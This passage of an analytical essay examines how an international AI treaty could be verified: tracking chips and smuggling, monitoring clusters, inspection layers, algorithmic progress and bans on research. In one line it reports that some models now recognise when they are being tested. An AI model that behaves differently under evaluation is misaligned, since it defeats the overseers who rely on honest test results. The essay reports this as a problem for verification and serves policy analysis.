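Everyone who owned a cluster above the limit would first have to declare it. Officials would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A company that had bought 2,000 chips but declared 1,500 would have to account for the other 500. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records. Scher and colleagues think the records would give some assurance even against secret government projects, since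 a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point.

Large sites are also hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts before cooling. That takes a substation and large transmission lines, which show up even on publicly available satellite images, and the waste heat is visible too. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be visible from space. It could also put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that it is still producing aluminium.

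Outside analysts already do some of this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. It bases this on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about the chips. It is encouraging that analysts could estimate this without access to the site, but Huawei wasn't trying to hide it.

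These methods stop working for small clusters. A thousand H100s draw 0.7 megawatts, and sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of different sizes. Some of their ratings are:

| H100-equivalents | Power drawn by the chips | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Sales records | Inspections |
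|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 11 kW | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |

The ratings are judgements, and the one for foreigners using sales records looks too generous. In a separate table for governments searching their own territory, Scher and colleagues rate these records as only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 chips or fewer. It is hard to see why they would be more useful to foreigners.

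To find small clusters, investigators would rely mostly on people. Data centres need technicians, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report a hidden one. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips and watch the repair trade. Governments could also encourage owners to come forward by buying their chips or offering cheap electricity at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy broken chips too, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

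### Why a small missing share is still too many

Finding 99% of the world's chips might not be enough. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the regime could fail if the untracked chips were enough for one large training run.

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, which is what Google's quarter share implies. If all the missing chips were wired together and ran at half speed with 16-bit numbers, they would reach the draft treaty's ban of 10²⁴ FLOP in these times:

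| Share of chips found | H100-equivalents missing | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 28 hours |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 12 days |
| 99.999% | 200 | 4 months |

The 200,000 chips in the top row could also repeat Grok 4's training in about two months. If the world's stock doubled and inspectors still found 99% of it, the number of missing chips would double too.

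The 200,000 chips in the top row would probably be noticed if they were all in one place, because they would draw 140 megawatts. The owner could spread them across several sites, but would then have to train over slow links. The hardest case seems to be a cluster of one or two thousand chips, which is too small for satellites to spot but could be used to break the ban within a month.

That result depends heavily on the limit. Two thousand chips would need about 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a cap that high, inspectors could tolerate missing many small clusters, at least until better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

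### Chips that have already gone missing

The best evidence on how many chips escape tracking comes from American export controls, which restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Several groups have tried to estimate how many reached China anyway.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

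Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Researchers who trace individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. But in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If the charges are true, one network moved chips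 worth more than a hundred times the shipments C4ADS traced.

Nvidia has had trouble tracking its own products. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang said that the company had obeyed the law and that the diversion happened further down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, after Megaspeed blocked some shipment inspections. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is investigating.

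This smuggling makes it hard to trace chips through sales records alone. It is less of a problem for a treaty with China, because the smugglers hid these chips from the American government, not necessarily from the Chinese one. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would be looking for them too, and many owners might declare their chips if Beijing told them to and promised not to punish them.

The United States would still have to decide whether to believe the resulting figure. Epoch AI's upper estimate is more than five times its lower one. If China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the United States could not tell from these estimates whether that was all of them or less than a third.

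### Following new chips from the factory

New chips should be easier to track than old ones, because so few companies make them. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and make sure that each one reached a monitored data centre. They could also check that count against the factory's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers provide this memory. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses eight stacks, for example, so a factory that received 8 million stacks and reported 900,000 Blackwells would have to account for the other 800,000 stacks.

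China's own chip industry makes this harder, though it is currently small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, together equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main obstacle to making more is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturing partner also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

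The 4% figure is reassuring for export controls but not for a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, because 880,000 H100-equivalents running together at half speed could do that much computation in under 40 minutes. A treaty would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Inspectors could not rely on counting memory stacks, because about half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use a slower type of memory that is easier to make and much more common.

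Chip parts can also escape control when the supply chain is concentrated. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. These parts escaped control before anyone assembled them into chips, so a tracking system would have to start with the parts.

After a chip leaves the factory, software can help confirm where it is. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore but actually in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply to a Singapore server in less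 than 26 milliseconds. Its owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already uses signal delay along with other data from servers, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person. Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse. So far, the tool covers about 1% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will have sold in 2025 and 2026.

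American law is moving more slowly. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that a House committee passed the bill in March 2026, but that it still wasn't law in early December, when several lawmakers hoped to attach it and related bills to the annual defence bill. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

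Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines if their information led to a successful case. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The payments could be large, and the scheme resembles the whistleblower programmes that Scher and colleagues want.

These tools target smugglers and careless customers. A government that wanted to hide chips could defeat them simply by disconnecting the chips from the internet. Scher and colleagues accept that software tracking is only a supplement, because owners can decline to install it and a determined state could probably break the security of today's chips. They suggest bundling the tracking with essential security updates, which would mostly catch private owners.

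### Moving clusters into monitored sites

Under the draft treaty, monitoring would not change who owned the chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they were and install cameras, seals and other equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to shared sites, and international inspectors would accompany the major transfers.

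Scher and colleagues want the largest clusters monitored first: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest above 16 within two years. These deadlines closely match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming, as they do, that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed, 10,000 chips would take 1.2 days, 1,000 would take 12 days, 100 would take 117 days and 16 would take two years.

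The match is close only at the boundaries. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 31 hours but would not have to be monitored until day 10. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish in less than three hours, so even monitoring that began on the first day might be too late. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this by having governments track large clusters before the agreement takes effect and by allowing AI companies to install the equipment in advance. All owners would also have to report their clusters on the first day, even if inspectors came later.

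This pace may be realistic for the first stage, since governments know where most large data centres are and a few companies own them, but it looks optimistic for the later stages. Congress has spent a year and a half on a bill that would only make exported chips report their location, while the draft treaty allows 100 days to find every cluster above 100 chips in every member country. The treaty's supporters would answer that states would sign it only if they were badly frightened, and that fear would make them move faster.

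### Checking what the chips compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Enforcing a treaty that banned some training but allowed inference would require knowing more than who the customers are.

Training and inference look different from outside because they use the network differently. In training, chips across a whole cluster repeatedly exchange the adjustments they have calculated for the weights, which sends a lot of data across the network. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and serve its own users, so it needs to exchange little data with other groups. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups, which would make large training runs very slow but barely affect inference. Scher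 and colleagues include devices that do this, called bandwidth limiters, in the equipment for monitored sites.

Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from inference. In the later rounds of training, a model produces many attempts at a task before a program adjusts the weights, and producing those attempts is inference. For much of the time, a site doing this kind of training would look as if it were serving customers.

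*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how rival states could check each other's computing. It draws on 18 interviews with experts and describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. In principle, any one layer could detect violations by itself if fully built, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

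| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | The chip records traces of what it runs | Security features are common, but using them to verify a treaty is only a proposal |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | Proposed |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much computing a site does, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Meters exist, but key parts of the analysis are unsolved |
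| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Used in other fields |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Long-established practice |

The layers that depend on people are available now, but most of those that need new technology aren't. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody knows how well the human layers would work, since a small, loyal team might keep its secret. Better lie detectors might help with interviews, but governments could also abuse them.

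The on-chip layer would give inspectors the closest view. Many chips already have secure boot, which stops them from starting with unapproved system software, and confidential computing, which shields a program and its data from other people with access to the machine. A chip with such features could keep a trustworthy log of its work. But China would have to trust that a processor designed in California had no hidden flaw that falsified the log or leaked secrets, and the United States would have to trust the same of a Huawei processor. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning chips and comparing their circuits with the published design, but researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably. Many existing chips might also need replacing.

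Separate devices avoid part of this problem, since both countries could examine them before installation and fit some versions to chips already in use. In outline, the sensor method would have a developer declare a training run and store copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors would pick an interval and rerun it on a small cluster that both sides have secured. If the result matches, the declaration was probably honest for that interval. Inspectors would then add up all the computing the site has declared and compare the total with an estimate based on its power use. If the total falls well short of the estimate, the site may have been doing undeclared work.

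At a large site, errors in the power estimate could easily hide a forbidden run. In a month, 100,000 H100s running at half speed do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than 1% of that. Inspectors would therefore need to examine individual jobs as well. Baker and colleagues designed their system for larger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. For example, 2,000 H100s running at half speed for three months would do nearly eight times the computation that Scher and colleagues forbid.

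For these reasons the draft treaty starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. On-chip controls would come later and allow fewer inspections and more freedom to use the chips. If no method were trusted enough, Barnett suggests states could switch their chips off and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. This is easy to check, but the states would lose everything useful the chips were doing.

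Some proposals would also have the chips enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission. Nvidia has rejected kill switches of any kind because it says they would give hackers a way in. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the company wrote in a statement reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a good argument against a hidden switch controlled by one government, but a weaker one against a published mechanism that needs several countries to agree, the kind of safeguard Baker and colleagues recommend. Even so, a published mechanism would attract attackers, since anyone who broke it could shut down much of the world's AI.

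### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

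An essay in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, uses this episode to argue that better monitoring technology may not be enough for AI. The figures of three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack that rival later.

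The conflict between inspection and secrecy is mild for some weapons and severe for others. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a factory full of commercial secrets to find out which. AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites did secret work, and how a leading company trained its models.

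The usual reply is that technology can separate evidence of compliance from secrets. A device might examine all activity in a data centre but report only whether the site kept to the limit. The essay calls this "filterability" and says that the inspected country must also be able to verify what the device collected, kept and passed on. Baker and colleagues similarly propose doing the analysis on small clusters that both countries guard, so that models and data do not leak.

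According to the essay, this would probably not fully work against a capable state. Even from a series of simple reports, a rival could learn how often a company ran experiments. By combining the reports with power use, satellite images and job advertisements, it might also work out the company's plans. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better systems. A country worried about what its rival might learn, now or later, could release less, but opponents of the agreement in the other country could then point to the remaining doubt and demand more inspections.

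These worries are reasonable, but their seriousness depends on the limit. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors have to account for nearly every hour of a large site's work, which reveals a lot about that work. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, even a site with 100,000 H100s would need months of uninterrupted training to break the rule, so inspectors could learn most of what they needed from the number of chips and a rough record of power use. Stricter limits therefore require more intrusive inspection, a drawback that their supporters seldom consider.

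The essay also considers a more modest agreement, which would let countries carry out large training runs if they declared them and allowed monitoring. Rivals might accept this to get early warning. But it would need much of the same inspection, and it would hold little interest for a country that expected a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance.

### Military sites

Armed forces have AI chips too, and they are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Barnett lists this as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Even a government that followed the rules might be unable to prove it, because its rivals could suspect that any missing chips were inside a closed base. States that expected a ban might also stockpile chips there beforehand.

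One answer is to count chips before they enter the base. If sales records showed that a country's armed forces had received 3,000 chips, the other parties would at least know how large a secret training run could be. This works best for chips that haven't been made yet, because inspectors can follow every one from the factory. It works badly for chips smuggled in years ago, of which China may have several hundred thousand.

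Another answer is to let inspectors in under strict conditions. Under "managed access", a practice from arms control, the host covers sensitive equipment and agrees in advance where inspectors may go and what they may measure. Inspectors might only need to confirm that a building contains no racks of computers, which Scher and colleagues say is obvious from inside. Inspection is harder if a base does contain an AI data centre for legitimate military purposes and the host refuses to reveal what it is used for. The parties could let each country keep an agreed number of unmonitored military chips, but under the draft treaty's limits that number would have to be very small, because 200 H100s at half speed could complete a banned training run in four months.

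A country could instead switch off the chips at its most secret sites and move its permitted work elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to enter the building, but only to confirm that the machines had no power.

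## Restricting algorithms and research

Even if inspectors found every AI chip in the world, a fixed limit on training compute would grow weaker each year as methods improved. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

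How urgently a treaty would need to restrict research depends on the rate of progress, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

### How fast a fixed limit decays

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year.

The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a standard formula for a model's error:

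L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants, of which E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the year, so that a 2023 model performs like a larger model from 2013. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates together give the yearly saving in compute. The required compute halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of a little under three each year.

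The higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also worked on the draft treaty. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by ability and, at each level, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. Along the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that weighted some levels more heavily, by Scher's own judgement, fell about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

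Neither method is very reliable. Ho has since reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and the published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year. Few developers disclose their training compute, so researchers often draw these lines through a handful of points, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold yearly improvement. The statistical method falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given time, which could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Developers also tune their models to do well on tests, which exaggerates progress under either method. Ho's best guess is a 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, from estimates between 2 and 400.

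The table below shows how these rates would affect the draft treaty's limits. The last column assumes a home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed, running at half its peak for a year, for a total of about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today takes 10²² after | The 16-chip cluster limit must fall to one chip after | A home computer could do today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in a year after |
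|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 8 months | 1.6 years |

Each time in the first column is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate. Once an ability takes only 10²² FLOP, developers can produce it without supervision.

This would not be a catastrophe in itself, since Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with 2025 methods. But suppose a more dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. A home computer could train it in a year after about 12 years if algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, 6 years if they became 10 times more efficient, or 3 years if they became 60 times more efficient. The real times might be longer because home computers have little memory for large networks. Scher and colleagues want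 a halt that could last for decades, so on any of these estimates it would eventually have to cover ordinary computers or fail.

The highest estimates probably overstate this danger. Developers can improve a small model with little compute by training it on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability for 3% of the training compute. Small models can catch up quickly this way, but under a ban they would have no dangerous large model to learn from.

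### How much computing the research needs

A limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed recent innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the innovations had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

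Around 2017, developers began replacing the LSTM, a type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that it needed hundreds of times less at the scale of 2023 models. This change, together with a better balance between model size and data, accounts for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

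If this is right, much of the apparently steady invention came from companies applying more and more compute to a few ideas. A ban on large training runs would then slow algorithmic progress too. It would also make new ideas harder to recognise, since a method that helps mainly at large scale may show little benefit in a small experiment.

However, their largest network had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. Epoch AI points out that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also did not test changes in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the recent gains.

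*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each took to develop. About half would still have been possible if nobody had owned more than eight H100 chips, or if total operations had been capped at the number used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and their inventors did not have to train a model to check them.

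The transformer appears in both studies. Its advantage grows with scale, but its inventors used a single machine with eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one H100 at half speed could do in under a day. So an idea that helps mainly at scale can still look promising on a small machine.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total compute used, including failed experiments, was higher. The compute behind a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend half of new innovations would need around 1,000 H100s or more by 2028. But researchers with few chips would presumably find ways to use less compute. DeepSeek, which worked under American export controls, reported training DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better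 chips for a Llama model that performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes from this that even very effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress, although some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

The draft treaty's chip rules would probably slow research considerably but leave much of it possible on clusters too small to need monitoring. Supporters of a long halt therefore have reason to restrict research as well. A halt of a year or two might work without research restrictions.

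### What the rules would forbid

The research that Scher and colleagues would ban includes work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered chips, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. They would also ban work on other approaches to AI, such as imitating the brain more closely, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Work close to the banned areas could continue under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

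A division of the treaty's technical body would classify projects and revise the boundaries between classes as the field changed. Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. They would have to punish violations and give scientists a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident.

The list of approved techniques for supervised training runs would help enforce the ban, because an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would not need to understand why the method worked or how much it helped.

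Applying the ban to research itself would be harder. FlashAttention, a technique introduced in 2022, lets a chip run a transformer faster by making better use of its memory. It leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it doesn't directly weaken a FLOP limit. But it would help a hidden cluster finish a forbidden training run sooner, just as it would help a hospital train a transformer to read scans. The draft allows research on medical diagnosis and bans whatever would "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed for superintelligence. Officials would have to decide which provision applied to a technique like this, preferably before researchers developed it.

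Scher and colleagues also want to offer researchers other jobs. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work. A similar scheme for AI would be expensive, given the salaries AI companies pay, but it would cost little compared with what those companies spend on chips.

### Checking that people obey

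*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. Some are ready to use, while others need years of work. Scher accepts that a few may prove undesirable.

Eight of the measures target secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer their families asylum. The American financial regulator already gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Researchers usually keep notes of their ideas and experiments, so inspectors could also search homes, offices and computers under an international warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a state has no right to refuse, but no state has ever asked for one. Police could pose as recruiters for a secret laboratory and see who accepted. Scher also includes lie detectors, but notes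 that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

Another twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as former AI companies that still serve old models. Auditors could work there full time, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The organisations could register research plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. An AI could screen all their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher doubts whether inspectors could be sure that nobody has bypassed the review, and that the reviewing AI is competent and cannot be fooled. Inspectors might also test an organisation's models and treat an unexplained improvement as a warning. But researchers cannot predict well how capable a model should be after a given amount of training, and some models now recognise when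 someone is testing them.

Five mechanisms deal with chips that inspectors already monitor. Scher thinks checking the code of training runs for new methods is especially valuable. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want to exploit it on a large cluster, which inspectors would be watching. The review would not help if the team also had enough hidden chips for the final training run. Software could also scan requests to AI models and block those for AI research. But running a model takes few chips, so this would work only if the monitoring covered nearly all chips.

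The remaining three would keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. One idea is to stop developers from making models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and capping scores on research tests. Scher concedes that no test can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Another is to keep companies' unpublished methods secret, which is difficult because a method's key insight may fit in a single sentence.

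Scher worries most about a secret data centre where people or AI systems could test ideas. Scher also warns that governments could misuse several of these tools for political repression, a danger much greater for monitoring software and searches than for whistleblower payments. Scher is unsure how easy verification would be. This uncertainty seems right, since hardly any of these methods have been tried in AI, and the precedents come mostly from fields where the forbidden activity needs rare materials or equipment that is easy to spot.

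### How many people the rules would affect

Inspectors' work would be easier if few people could do the research. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in several leading developers' technical reports and estimated that about 5,000 people do this research at the top AI companies. They think a few hundred of these people are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, about a million work for the most relevant chip companies, and tens of millions have some basic knowledge of AI.

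Tracking a few thousand well-known specialists looks feasible, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would probably attract attention. But this tracking could miss the people who matter, because a new approach to AI might come from a small group with ordinary computers and no record in the field.

The ban would not need to stop everyone, though. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because investors would leave and most scientists obey the law. The compute needed for a given ability falls from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years at the threefold rate and in 1.1 years at the sixtyfold rate. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would lengthen these times to 42 and 11 years.

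Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the people who continued could concentrate on the best ideas. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress, and a few people working illegally might find something similar. Still, the calculation suggests that an imperfect ban could gain a lot of time, as long as the research still depended on people.

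### When AI does the research

That condition was already weakening in late 2026. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

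People still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's summary that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

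Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR's measure also favours tasks that are easy to score, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Larger estimates are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company's developers produce eight times as much code as they did before they had AI agents, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

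METR measured how fast one company's models improved, not how fast compute requirements fell. If both sped up equally, compute requirements would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about two years instead of four.

The larger problem is that the draft treaty leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. METR's findings suggest that this is no longer true of the best models, at least when skilled people use them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated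 research. A treaty signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how people use such models from the start.

If AI systems could do the research alone, controls on people would lose most of their effect. A secret project needs both experts and chips today, but it would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Interviews, career tracking and rewards for informants could still expose the people running the machines, but there might be very few such people. Scher sees an advantage in that governments can monitor software closely with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face in monitoring scientists.

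### The precedent of encryption

Governments have tried to control knowledge about computing before. In the early 1990s the United States listed strong encryption software as a defence article, so exporting it required a licence, just as exporting weapons did. Scher and colleagues cite these rules, which lasted in that form until 1996, as a precedent for restricting AI research.

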